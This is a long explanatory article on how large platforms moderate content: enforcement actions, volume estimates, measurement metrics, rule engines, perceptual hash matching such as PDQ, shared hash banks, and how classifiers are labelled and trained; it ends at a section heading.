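# How large platforms moderate content at scale, and why most enforcement decisions are not made by hand

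## How much content is there, and what does moderating it involve?

Content moderation means deciding whether users' posts and accounts comply with a platform's rules or the law, and then acting on the decision. Every service that publishes material from its users does some of it. The largest, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, receive hundreds of millions or even billions of posts each day, and software makes most of the decisions. The definition in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, covers activities "whether automated or not" that aim at detecting, identifying and addressing illegal content or material that breaks a provider's terms, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It includes both a filter that blocks an upload before anyone sees it and a lawyer's week of work on one case.

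### Enforcement actions, and the rules behind them

Removal is the enforcement action most people know, but platforms have milder and harsher ones. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing that state law requires of the company, covers most of the range:

- removing a video, livestream or comment;
- reducing distribution, so that the post stays up but the recommendation system leaves it out (TikTok calls such a video ineligible for the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos);
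- putting a warning label or an opt-in screen in front of the post;
- setting an age limit;
- giving the account a strike, which is a recorded violation that counts towards a ban;
- suspending the account, or one feature of it such as direct messages, for a time;
- banning the account permanently.

A platform may also block a search term or hashtag, stop a creator earning money from a stream, or pass a case to the police. Actions milder than removal are common. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 188.3 million videos and issued warnings or cut off earnings on 47.2 million livestream sessions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

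Decisions about single posts can lead to the loss of an account through strikes. TikTok counts strikes separately for each policy area or feature, gives more weight to those for hateful ideologies than to those for spam, and lets them expire after 90 days. An account that reaches the limit in one area may be permanently banned, even if some of the decisions behind its strikes were wrong.

Most of these actions enforce a platform's own rules rather than the law. These rules, which Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) calls Community Standards, may forbid legal content such as nudity. A country's law may also forbid a post that the rules allow, and the platform can then block the post in that country alone, which is known as a geoblock. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the company restricted over 27 million items under local law in the second half of 2025 although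 its own standards permitted them. This was down from 84.6 million in the same period a year earlier, mainly because there were fewer automated geoblocks in Indonesia. Software therefore does much of the legal enforcement too, at least where a government demands it in bulk.

In the EU, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons that cites either a law or a clause of the platform's terms. The European Commission collects these statements in a public database. Kieran Maynard, who analysed the database as a personal project, found that the restrictions are overwhelmingly based on platforms' terms rather than laws. Google Shopping files the large majority of the entries, nearly all of them for product listings, so the overall split reflects shop listings more than social media posts.

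### Who does the work

Policy writers draft the rules. TikTok (2026) told a committee of British MPs that its policy writers belong to the Trust and Safety department, which has sole responsibility for what the platform permits and whose head reports to the chief executive. The company put its 2025 spending on trust and safety at $2 billion. Besides the public rules, platforms have extensive internal instructions that guide decisions. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* adds that decisions also depend on less visible influences, namely the unwritten norms and engineering choices of employees and executives.

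Engineers turn the rules into software. Much of it consists of classifiers, models that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Other staff update the detection rules, adding keywords as users invent new spellings or new kinds of harm appear.

Reviewers, also known as moderators, look at individual posts. Many of them work for outside contractors. They get posts that the software flags but cannot decide on, posts that users report, videos that are gaining a large audience, and appeals. Their decisions also become training data for the classifiers. Specialists handle cases that need more knowledge. TikTok's misinformation moderators, for instance, have extra training and a collection of claims that fact-checkers have already examined.

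People outside the companies also help with moderation. Users report posts, and hundreds of safety organisations have their own channel for reporting content to TikTok. On Reddit, volunteers chosen from each community write and enforce its rules, while the company enforces a minimum set of rules across all communities.

### A worked estimate of the volume

TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, IT-Online reported. That works out to about 37 billion uploads in the quarter, or just over 400 million a day.

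If one person looked at each video once, for 30 seconds, the viewing would take about 3.4 million hours a day. A reviewer who watches for six hours a shift gets through 720 videos, so the platform would need about 570,000 reviewers on shift every day, including weekends. If each reviewer worked five days a week, the platform would have to employ about 800,000.

The 0.5% is rounded, so the actual share could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.55%. That puts the uploads between about 33 and 41 billion and the daily shift between roughly 520,000 and 630,000 people. For the second quarter, TikTok reported the number of published videos directly, at more than 42.2 billion.

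| | First quarter 2026 (inferred) | Second quarter 2026 (counted) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 184.0 million | 188.3 million |
| Videos uploaded | about 37 billion | 42.2 billion |
| Uploads per day | about 410 million | about 464 million |
| Hours per day at 30 seconds each | 3.4 million | 3.9 million |
| People on six-hour shifts | about 570,000 | about 640,000 |

The 30 seconds are an assumption. Halving them would halve the workforce, but still leave more than a quarter of a million people on shift. The estimate also leaves out comments, livestreams, appeals and second reviews, which would require more people. Facebook had about 15,000 human moderators in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

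Most of that labour would also turn up nothing. TikTok removed about one video in 224 in the second quarter, so a reviewer watching uploads at random would find about three removable videos per shift. TikTok instead runs automated checks on every upload before it appears. Software alone accounted for 183.3 million of the quarter's removals, or 97.4%. That leaves about five million removals by other routes, or about 55,000 a day.

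Meta's volume is larger still. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the output of Facebook and Instagram at "hundreds of billions of pieces of content" in three months, of which Meta removed less than 1%. That means at least 200 billion items, or more than two billion a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing every item once would take about a million people working six hours a day.

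### Speed, languages and consistency

The volume of content is harder to handle because there is little time to work through it. A post does its harm when people see it, and a few posts reach a huge audience almost at once while others sit for years without a viewer (Facebook, 2019). Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gave the example of hate speech that gets a million views in ten minutes, which is far worse than a post that gets ten views in thirty. The company compared its removals queue to triage in an emergency room, where the most critical cases go first.

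Harmful posts are best stopped before anyone sees them, and software is better placed to do that than human reviewers, however many a platform hires. According to TikTok, over 96% of what its automated systems took down in 2024 had no views. Having a person check each upload first would mean holding 400 million videos a day. Removing posts later is less effective. Of the videos TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2026, 92.7% came down within 24 hours of posting, but nearly 14 million stayed up for longer.

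Platforms cannot move reviewers freely between languages, because someone who reads only Polish cannot help with a surge of posts in Tagalog. TikTok moderates in more than 70 languages but publishes its Community Guidelines in more than 40, so some users may be unable to read the rules in their own language. Software eases the staffing problem, but it has trouble with sarcasm, new slang and non-European languages. Results are also harder to check in less widely spoken languages. Meta estimates how much violating material people see by sampling posts in some languages, but it enforces its rules in many more.

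Decisions also have to be consistent. Two users who post the same picture expect the same outcome, whoever reviews it, but reviewers may judge it differently. Northeastern University gives the example of a photograph of breastfeeding, which some people regard as close to pornography and others as ordinary life. Training narrows such differences, although constant revisions to the guidelines make it less effective. Changes in training can also shift how reviewers as a group label content. The measured share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

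### How platforms measure the result

Five terms recur in any discussion of how well this works.

- Base rate is the share of all posts that break a given rule, before any detection.
- Precision is the share of correct decisions among the items a platform acts on, meaning those that really broke the rules.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches.
- Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that are views of violating content.
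- Proactive rate is the share of the items a platform acts on that it found before any user reported them.

These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose users publish a million posts and 5,000 of them break a rule, a base rate of 0.5%. The software acts on 4,400 posts, of which 4,000 are real violations, so precision is 91% and recall is 80%. If users had reported only 44 of the 4,400 beforehand, the proactive rate is 99%, even though 1,000 violations are still up. How much those 1,000 matter depends on how often people see them. If together they draw 2,000 of the platform's ten million views, prevalence is 0.02%. If one of them goes viral and draws 100,000 views, prevalence passes 1%.

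The proactive rate is the easiest of the five to misread. Meta's *Proactive rate* states that the metric does not count violations the company missed, and gives the example of spammers who post the same malicious link ten million times. Catching that link early raises the rate, even though the detection technology has not improved.

Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label the content in a sample of views, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties, according to its *Prevalence* page. The estimate is a range, such as 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000, and excludes private messages. Meta's *Precision* describes a similar procedure that samples enforcement actions instead of views. By this method, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Recall is harder to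 establish because it requires an estimate of the violations that nobody found. TikTok's removal rate of 0.4 or 0.5% differs from the base rate of violations because it includes videos removed by mistake and omits violations that TikTok missed.

### From user reports to classifiers

In its early years, Facebook relied on users to report posts they thought inappropriate, and teams of employees reviewed those posts one by one, according to *How We Review Content*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic by two of the company's directors, King and Gotimer. The exception was spam, which Facebook had for years handled with automation first.

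Proactive detection of other violations grew from about 2017. When Facebook first published figures on hate speech, its systems had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed before a user reported it; by 2021 the share was over 97% (Facebook, 2021). In between, according to King and Gotimer, the company extended its automation-first approach from spam to every type of violation. Software removed posts that were extremely likely to be violations and ranked the rest for reviewers by severity, likelihood of violation and how fast they were spreading. By then reviewers were working largely from home, which made automation even more useful. Keller (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation*, a primer on classifiers, judged that automation had become essential for large platforms but that the available tools were far from perfect.

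Platforms have not all moved in the same direction on automation. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech, and it then narrowed its automated systems to focus on illegal activity and the most serious violations. It took down much less content afterwards. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. At TikTok, by contrast, automation's share of removals rose from 96.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 97.4% in the second, the highest the company had recorded.

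## What happens to a post between upload and a decision?

Platforms disclose only parts of their moderation process, but engineering papers and official filings from several companies describe a similar sequence. Software splits the post into its components, compares it with known violations, scores it and applies written rules to the scores. This can finish before the post appears, and the same post may go through the process again weeks later.

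### One video, step by step

Suppose a man who makes replica pistols for film sets uploads a 40-second video. He holds up one of the replicas, explains how he made it and names a price, while his phone number appears on screen. The platform's rules forbid selling guns but allow props. This platform and its scores are fictional, but the steps follow those of real systems.

The software first splits the video into parts it can check separately. It takes still frames, perhaps one per second, turns the speech into a transcript and converts the phone number on the screen to text. It adds the title, the description and facts about the account, such as its age and past strikes. TikTok's checks before publication cover images, audio, keywords, titles and descriptions.

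The next step is hash matching, which compares compact fingerprints of the file with a bank of fingerprints of known violations. TikTok, for example, checks uploads against lists of known child sexual abuse imagery from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A match with either list can settle a case at once. The prop maker filmed his video that morning, so it matches nothing in the bank.

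Classifiers then score the new material. In The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works (Even When It Doesn't)*, Long Fei, a former technical lead for trust and safety infrastructure at YouTube, described two layers of models. Some detect signals such as guns or blood, and others use those signals to determine whether a video shows gun violence. For the prop maker, an image model might find a gun in 31 of the 40 frames while a text model finds a price and a phone number. A model for weapon sales then combines these signals into a score of 0.72.

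The score does nothing by itself. Meta (2022) describes prediction and enforcement as separate systems: a model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and the enforcement software then deletes it, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. Many platforms make that choice with a rule engine, software that combines scores, matches and account history through written conditions. The fictional platform has three:

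- above 0.95, remove the video;
- between 0.60 and 0.95, leave it up but keep it out of recommendations;
- between 0.60 and 0.95 on an account with a recent strike for weapons, hold it for a reviewer.

The prop maker has no strikes, so his video goes up with reduced distribution.

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla on the company's defences against spam and phishing, gives an example of a rule that combined such conditions. The rule applied only to messages. It sent a message to the recipient's spam folder if the message contained a link, a classifier named "fakers" scored above 0.41, and a classifier for bad links scored above 0.74. Neither threshold is very high, but narrowing a classifier in this way can make it much more precise without causing it to miss many more violations.

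Finally, the system records what happened and tells the user. A log entry for the video might hold the scores, the rule that applied, the action and the time. When TikTok removes content, it tells the user why and lets them appeal. Users can also appeal when a video stays up but is ineligible for the For You feed. Software can fill in the notice from the log, so the prop maker may receive an explanation even though nobody has watched his video.

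### Why the same post comes back

TikTok may send a video to moderators if its views surge, even though it passed the automated check on upload. User reports also trigger a new check. TikTok uses software to deal quickly with reports of clear-cut violations and leaves new or complex ones to its staff.

A decision about someone else's post can also determine what happens to a new one. Meta says its technology acts on new posts that match or nearly match a known violation. According to VentureBeat's *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation*, Pinterest groups posts with similar images under a single "image signature". Its models score the signature, and every post that shares it gets the same decision.

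The decision also depends on what other users do. Facebook's 2011 system, for example, counted how often people had posted a given link in the past hour and updated such counts within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Once a day, it also calculated how many different people had posted each link. A link that passed in the morning could therefore fail in the afternoon, after thousands of other accounts had shared it.

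The platform may also change its rules. Suppose gun sellers start putting phone numbers in their videos, and the fictional platform responds with a new rule that removes any video that scores above 0.70 for weapon sales and shows a phone number. If staff also apply the rule to older posts, the prop maker's video comes down three weeks after he uploaded it, even though neither the video nor its score has changed.

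### Time, cost and scale

Checks that run before publication have to finish while the user waits. In 2011 Facebook kept the delay under 50 milliseconds for checks that held up a user's action. It ran 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 per second. In 2015 its rule engine, Sigma, handled more than a million requests per second and still had to respond before a message or post could go through, according to Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell*.

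Checks that are too slow to run before publication have to run afterwards. Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker*, from 2014, describes three systems that differed in how quickly they had to work. Scarecrow checked each action before it took effect and could block it or demand a captcha. Sniper ran continuously after publication, using models and data that were too slow for Scarecrow. Periodic jobs examined behaviour over longer spans, where delay mattered least. Turning on the pre-publication checks cut spam on the service by 55%.

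A fast decision can also be better than a more accurate one made later. Stein and colleagues argued that a false positive rate of 2% today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, is better than 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. They were writing about phishing and spam, which spread quickly as attackers take over more accounts. The argument is weaker for a slow-moving case, such as a dispute over satire, where a day's delay does less damage.

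Reddit's engine, Rule-Executor-V2, applies rules to the stream of events on the site. Raja's *How Reddit Uses Flink Stream Joins in Its Real-Time Safety Systems* describes a companion system that joins scores from slower models to that stream so that the rules can use them. By 2026, Reddit took less than five seconds from detecting hate or violence in English text to acting on it, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

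The other limit is the computing resources each item needs. *Osprey*, by Miller and Ayu, reports that the chat platform Discord runs about 400 million events a day through its rule engine and that the average event triggers about 500 rules. That makes some 200 billion rule evaluations a day. Comparing an email address with a known one uses almost no resources, but fetching data from another service or running a large model uses much more. Engineers therefore try to do the heavy work once and reuse the result. Facebook's engine computed a value only once per request even if many rules needed it, and Pinterest scores images by signature so that it doesn't have to score each copy. Platforms can also run a lightweight model on everything and a heavier one only on what the first passes on, an arrangement known as a cascade.

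Data sources sometimes fail during a check. In Facebook's 2011 system, a rule could then use a default value or a different signal, so some decisions depended partly on which of the company's servers were responding.

Livestreams are harder to check because there is no finished file, so software has to sample the stream as it airs and can act only on what viewers have already seen. Most video and chat on Twitch happens in real time, and models may have to handle thousands of requests per second, according to Tencer, Evans and Ren in *Scaling ML Workflows for Real-Time Moderation Challenges at Twitch*. Comments take less computing to process but arrive in great numbers, and a short reply often makes sense only next to the post above it. TikTok leaves part of this work to livestream hosts, who can filter comments, block keywords and mute viewers.

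### One engine, many rules

Platforms tend to use one system for many kinds of abuse, because building a separate one for each would be wasteful. Pinterest uses its rule engine, Guardian, against spam, fraud, account takeovers and unsafe content. Each rule in a shared engine can apply to a single product or region. Facebook's engineers put regional differences in the rules because adding them to the classifiers would have made the classifiers worse. A post can therefore get the same score everywhere but be removed in only one country.

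Several rules may apply to the same post and call for different actions. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash handles this in its fraud engine, which uses a fixed procedure to reduce the competing outcomes to one final effect. The paper is about fraudulent orders, but a moderation engine would need a similar procedure if one rule hid a post and another recommended it. Discord's engine likewise gathers the effects of all the rules that apply and handles them together at the end.

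Wilson, Goh and colleagues at Meta (2025) point out in *Predictive Response Optimization* that written rules do not adapt when attackers learn to get around an action, and that each new type of action needs new rules. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and measuring the results. For each account, it predicts how much abuse each available action would prevent and how much it would burden an ordinary user, then picks the action that best balances the two.

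In a trial against scraping, the automated copying of user data, the system cut abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with the existing rules, without harming measures of ordinary use. The paper attributes the gap between the two platforms to differences in how mature the compared systems were. When a bug changed how one action worked, the system stopped choosing that action without human intervention. The trial did not cover posts, where harm is harder to count than scraping requests. If the method were extended to posts, staff would set the goals and limits but would no longer write the conditions that trigger a removal.

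### The tools

Facebook's Sigma is the best-documented early rule engine. Other parts of the site queried it to check, for example, whether a post was spam, and it drew on a dozen data sources to answer, according to Facebook's *Open-sourcing Haxl, a library for Haskell*. Staff first wrote the rules in an in-house language called FXL. By 2015 Facebook had replaced FXL with Haskell, an established programming language, which let the same hardware handle 20 to 30% more traffic. The company built Haxl, a framework that automatically groups requests for data and runs them at the same time, so people who understood spam could write rules without having to manage the engine's performance.

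Osprey, Discord's engine, works in a similar way and is open to anyone. Each event, such as a login attempt or a message, arrives as a small packet of data. A rule might check whether the email address belongs to a known spammer and, if it does, label the account "spammer" and return the verdict "reject". Rules can also call a model, such as one that scores links for spam between 0 and 1. Discord had 2,288 rules in December 2025, and each ran about 87 million times a day on average.

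Discord donated Osprey to ROOST, a nonprofit that offers free safety software. The social network Bluesky and the messaging network Matrix already use it, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. The licence lets any organisation run and change the software on its own servers. Platforms still have to write their own rules, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Two services that use Osprey may therefore treat the same post differently.

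Cases that need a person go to a reviewer console. The nonprofit ROOST built its console, Coop, on technology it acquired from the company Cove, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*. Coop collects user reports and automatically flagged posts in queues and routes them to the right staff. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* lists features that protect reviewers from distressing material, such as greyscale images, adjustable blurring and videos that start muted.

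A console can also leave out information that a reviewer needs. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The Markup that he could see little beyond the post itself. If someone spelled out a slur across a series of images, a reviewer looking at one of them would not have noticed the slur.

Platforms need dedicated software to add entries to fingerprint banks, compare uploads against them and trigger actions. Meta's open-source hasher-matcher-actioner does this, and Coop can connect to it. Companies also pool their banks. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a forum in 2017 that runs a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist material.

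Decision logs let staff find out later why a decision was made. Osprey stores its results in a searchable database, where an investigator can look up an account's history or spot an unusual spike in new accounts. Because these records can contain private data, Discord requires staff to justify access to some of them. Teams also use past data from the logs to test new rules.

### How a rule goes live

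Rule engines let platforms change their defences quickly. Before BotMaker, Twitter needed hours or days to write, test and release a change to its spam defences. Afterwards it could react in minutes, and edits to existing rules went live in seconds. Discord can also push new rules to its servers without releasing new software. This speed helps against spammers, who change tactics constantly, but it also means that a careless condition in a rule takes effect just as quickly.

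Companies therefore test rules in stages. DoorDash's fraud team gives one of the clearest accounts:

| Stage | What the rule runs on | Effect on users | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Recorded past requests | None | What the rule would have caught, and how different versions compare |
| Shadow mode | Live traffic | None | Which users it would affect, and where it overlaps with other rules |
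| Experiment | Live traffic, in separate groups of users | Only within those groups | Whether a stricter version works better |
| Live | Live traffic, often widened gradually | Full | How it performs in practice |

Coop has similar settings. In the documentation that Blacksky hosts, a "Background" rule runs on every incoming item and records what it would have caught, but takes no action. ROOST's permissions also let analysts write background rules and run backtests, but not create or edit live rules.

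A backtest can miss how attackers will adapt to a new rule, because it uses tactics from before the rule existed. Shadow mode shows which posts a rule would remove but not how users would react, because it takes no action on the posts. Facebook's 2011 system dealt with this by exempting a small group of users from a live rule. Engineers could then check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that the classifier had labelled as unwanted.

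A platform may decide whether to release a model by comparing it with people. Roblox (2025) says it deploys AI only where it performs significantly better than humans at scale in both precision and recall. Platforms can also release a tool to some communities before others. According to Android Authority, Reddit tried its Rules Hub, which uses a language model to enforce subreddit rules, in more than 700 communities before offering it to newly created ones. Reddit said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

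After release, staff watch for sudden changes and can withdraw the rule. A jump in removals may mean the rule is faulty, but a new wave of spam causes the same jump, so teams need other signals, such as appeals, complaints or samples checked by reviewers. Wilson and colleagues counted users' bug reports as one sign of wrongful action, since people who run into a mistaken block often think the site is broken. When the team saw signs that the system was too strict on Facebook or Instagram's mobile website, it added another measure of user experience, and the number of users leaving fell by 68%. Withdrawing a rule stops new errors, but the posts it has already removed stay down until someone restores them.

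Jiang and Upadhyaya describe their rules as configuration, meaning settings that staff can change without rewriting the program. Most moderation decisions come from such settings. Suppose the fictional platform receives 464 million uploads a day, as TikTok did in the second quarter of 2026, and the new rule about phone numbers catches one upload in 10,000, or about 46,000 videos a day. Before release, the team checks 200 videos that the rule caught in shadow mode and finds that 190 do offer guns for sale. If the sample is representative, the rule will wrongly remove about 2,300 videos a day, and the staff who approved it will have seen almost none of them.

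## How does software recognise a post that breaks a rule?

Rule engines get most of their information from hash matching, which finds copies of known violations, and from classifiers, which score new posts. Matching makes fewer mistakes but works only on material already on file.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash. With a cryptographic hash function, even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different hash. Changing one pixel is enough, according to Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a primer from Britain's communications regulator. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches hardly ever happen. But a photograph no longer matches once someone saves it in another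 format, and apps often convert pictures when people share them.

Perceptual hash functions give similar hashes to pictures that look similar. In a simple example from Ofcom, the software turns the picture grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid and works out the average brightness of each square. It then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average of all 25 and a 0 for each that is darker. Compressing or shrinking the picture hardly changes which squares are brighter than average, so the 25 digits stay nearly the same.

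The tools that platforms use are more elaborate. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most common one in work against child abuse, also divides the picture into squares, but it records how strong the edges in each square are. Facebook released its own tool, PDQ, to the public in 2019, as Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, announced for the company. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation of an open-source version, sets out how it works:

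1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and turn it grey.
2. Smooth it and reduce it further, to 64 by 64.
3. Describe the result as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keep the strengths of the 256 broadest.
4. Find the median of these 256 numbers. Write a 1 for every number above it and a 0 for the rest.

The result is a hash of 256 binary digits, or bits. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. Meta recommends discarding the hash of any picture that scores 49 or less, because a picture with hardly any detail, such as a photograph of a blank wall, does not give a reliable hash.

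### Comparing two fingerprints

To compare two PDQ hashes, the software counts the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Suppose the bank holds a known image and a user uploads a slightly compressed copy. The first 16 of the 256 bits might look like this:

| | Bits 1–4 | Bits 5–8 | Bits 9–12 | Bits 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the bank | 1011 | 0010 | 1110 | 0101 |
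| New upload | 1011 | 0110 | 1110 | 0100 |

The sixth and sixteenth bits of the two hashes differ. If the remaining 240 bits contain another 12 differences, the distance is 14. Meta's recommended limit is 31, so the upload counts as a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers linked to the Australian Federal Police, gives the limit as 30. This makes almost no difference in practice, because distances between PDQ hashes are nearly always even.

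The 256-bit hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. If the bits behaved exactly like coin tosses, two hashes would differ in 31 or fewer bits less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons. A platform that checked two billion uploads a day against 12 million hashes would make about 24,000 trillion comparisons each day, so chance alone would practically never produce a match.

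False matches come from pictures with similar layouts. Ofcom points out that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits of the hash were more predictable than others within a given type of picture. Passport photographs, for instance, nearly all show a head and shoulders against a plain background.

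The Australian team also tested which changes to an image prevent a match. They altered 225,887 images that police had seized in ten child abuse investigations and compared each altered copy with its original, using the limit of 30.

| Change to the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Saved in a different file format | 99.96% still matched |
| Reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side | Nearly all still matched |
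| Reduced to 32 pixels | Unreliable |
| Short text added in a corner | Most still matched |
| Large opaque logo added in a corner | Just over half no longer matched |
| Less than 5% of the picture cropped away | Match already lost |
| Rotated by more than about 5 degrees | Match usually lost |

PDQ therefore usually matches images despite the accidental changes that apps make, but often misses them after some edits that a person can make in seconds. Computing eight versions of each hash, to cover quarter turns and mirror images, partly fixes this but slows the search. For cropped images, the closest of the eight was still about 57 bits away on average, so catching them would mean nearly doubling the limit and accepting more false matches. Platforms can set the limit themselves, but a tighter limit misses more altered copies. A determined attacker can also target the hash function directly,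 altering a harmful image just enough to avoid a match or changing a harmless one to trigger a false match.

### Matching videos

The simplest way to match videos is to treat each one as a series of pictures. Meta offers a tool called vPDQ that hashes individual frames and counts how many similar frames two videos share. If 34 of the 40 frames in a new clip match frames of a known video, the clip is probably a copy with a few seconds changed.

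TMK+PDQF, which Facebook released together with PDQ, instead condenses the whole video into one 258-kilobyte signature. It converts the video to 15 frames per second, describes each frame with a variant of PDQ and averages the descriptions over different stretches of time. To save time, the software first compares one-kilobyte summaries of two signatures, and compares the rest only if the summaries score at least 0.7 out of 1. The second comparison must also score at least 0.7. In tests on 3,366 videos, Dalins and colleagues found that the method handled lower picture quality, smaller frames and new file formats well, but missed many copies when a five-second title screen was added at the start.

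Platforms have been slower to adopt video matching than image matching. Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* includes a survey of 57 companies in this industry group, which works against child sexual exploitation. For images, 37 used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ. Few used the video format TMK+PDQF, and 13 had no video hashing. Companies that do hash videos use different formats, which cannot be compared, so one company may be unable to check its uploads against another's list. A joint project of Meta, Google and two child protection organisations has been rehashing known abuse videos in several formats, and had processed more than 784,000 by the end of 2025.

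### Shared banks

Because a hash is small and does not reveal the picture, organisations can share lists of hashes without passing on the material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, runs one such list. Its analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its hash. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to receive it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its own list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

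Matching works well for child sexual abuse material because the same files circulate for years. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, only 28% were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over two decades. The legal basis for matching is less secure in some places than in others. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* reports that in July 2026 the EU restored an exemption from its privacy rules that lets platforms search for this material voluntarily. The exemption runs until April 2028 and does not cover certain end-to-end encrypted messages.

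The bank for terrorist material belongs to the industry's joint forum, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). GIFCT (2025) reported that the bank contained about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024, an average of five or six hashes per item. The bank first covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It later expanded to videos filmed by attackers, and then to their manifestos. TikTok, Snap and Roblox were among the companies that joined the forum in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

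Each member company decides how to use the bank and what to do about a match, so a hash added by one member has no automatic effect on the others' platforms. Members can also record whether they agree that an entry belongs in the bank, but only about 2% of the hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2024.

Hash matching compares only the files, a limit that matters more for terrorism than for child abuse. No caption makes an abuse image acceptable, so a match can settle the case. But the most common label in the GIFCT bank is "glorification of terrorist acts", and whether a video glorifies an attack depends partly on who posts it and why. A supporter, a news programme and a group that documents war crimes may all post the same footage with practically the same hash. A mistaken entry also affects everyone who posts the same picture, as happened when Meta added a cartoon criticising the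 Colombian police to its bank.

### Turning a rule into labels

A new insult won't match anything in a bank of known violating content, so platforms need classifiers for most of what their rules forbid. These models learn from examples, and turning a written rule into a set of examples takes several steps.

Most users would understand a public rule such as "Do not attack people because of their race, religion, sex or disability", but someone labelling 500 posts a day would soon meet cases it doesn't settle. Is "go back where you came from" an attack? Does an insult to a church count as an insult to its members? Does the rule apply to a woman who repeats abuse she received in order to complain about it? Internal instructions settle such questions with definitions and sample posts. In interviews for Ofcom, staff at several platforms described how hard it is to define a harm precisely (Winder,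 Marsden and Rotundo, 2023, *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*). Labellers have to decide any cases the instructions don't cover.

The next task is to find posts to label. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 tweets would contain only about 290 hateful ones. Large platforms instead draw training data from a filtered part of their live traffic and have people label posts that the current model is unsure about. This provides many more useful examples, but the training data can contain too few of the kinds of posts that the filters have always missed.

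Trained annotators then label the posts, sometimes with help from outside experts such as psychologists. They often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a public collection of posts that people have labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In a separate test set, they split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts. Most platforms' rules depend on this distinction, because they usually allow posts that are merely rude.

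Disagreement also varies between languages. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), people labelled tweets in English, Greek and French. Annotators split between "yes" and "no" on 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French. The new labels also agreed poorly with those the same tweets already had in older datasets, partly because the older datasets used other definitions. A company that trains its model on another group's labels therefore also adopts that group's definitions.

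When annotators disagree, the majority vote usually decides the label. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, it is labelled hateful in the training data, as if all three had agreed. An alternative is to record the label as 0.67, which preserves the disagreement. The choice affects what the trained classifier's score means.

### Training a classifier

Training usually starts with a model that has already processed a great deal of ordinary text. The software converts each labelled post into numbers, from which the model computes a score between 0 and 1. The software then calculates a penalty based on how far the score is from the label. For a post labelled hateful, a common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 1.61 for a score of 0.2. For a post labelled not hateful, the same formula applies to one minus the score. The software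 adjusts the model's internal settings in small steps to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

If annotators disagree about a post but its label is 1, the penalty is lowest when the score is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty despite the disagreement. If the label is 0.67, the penalty is lowest when the score is 0.67.

### What a score means

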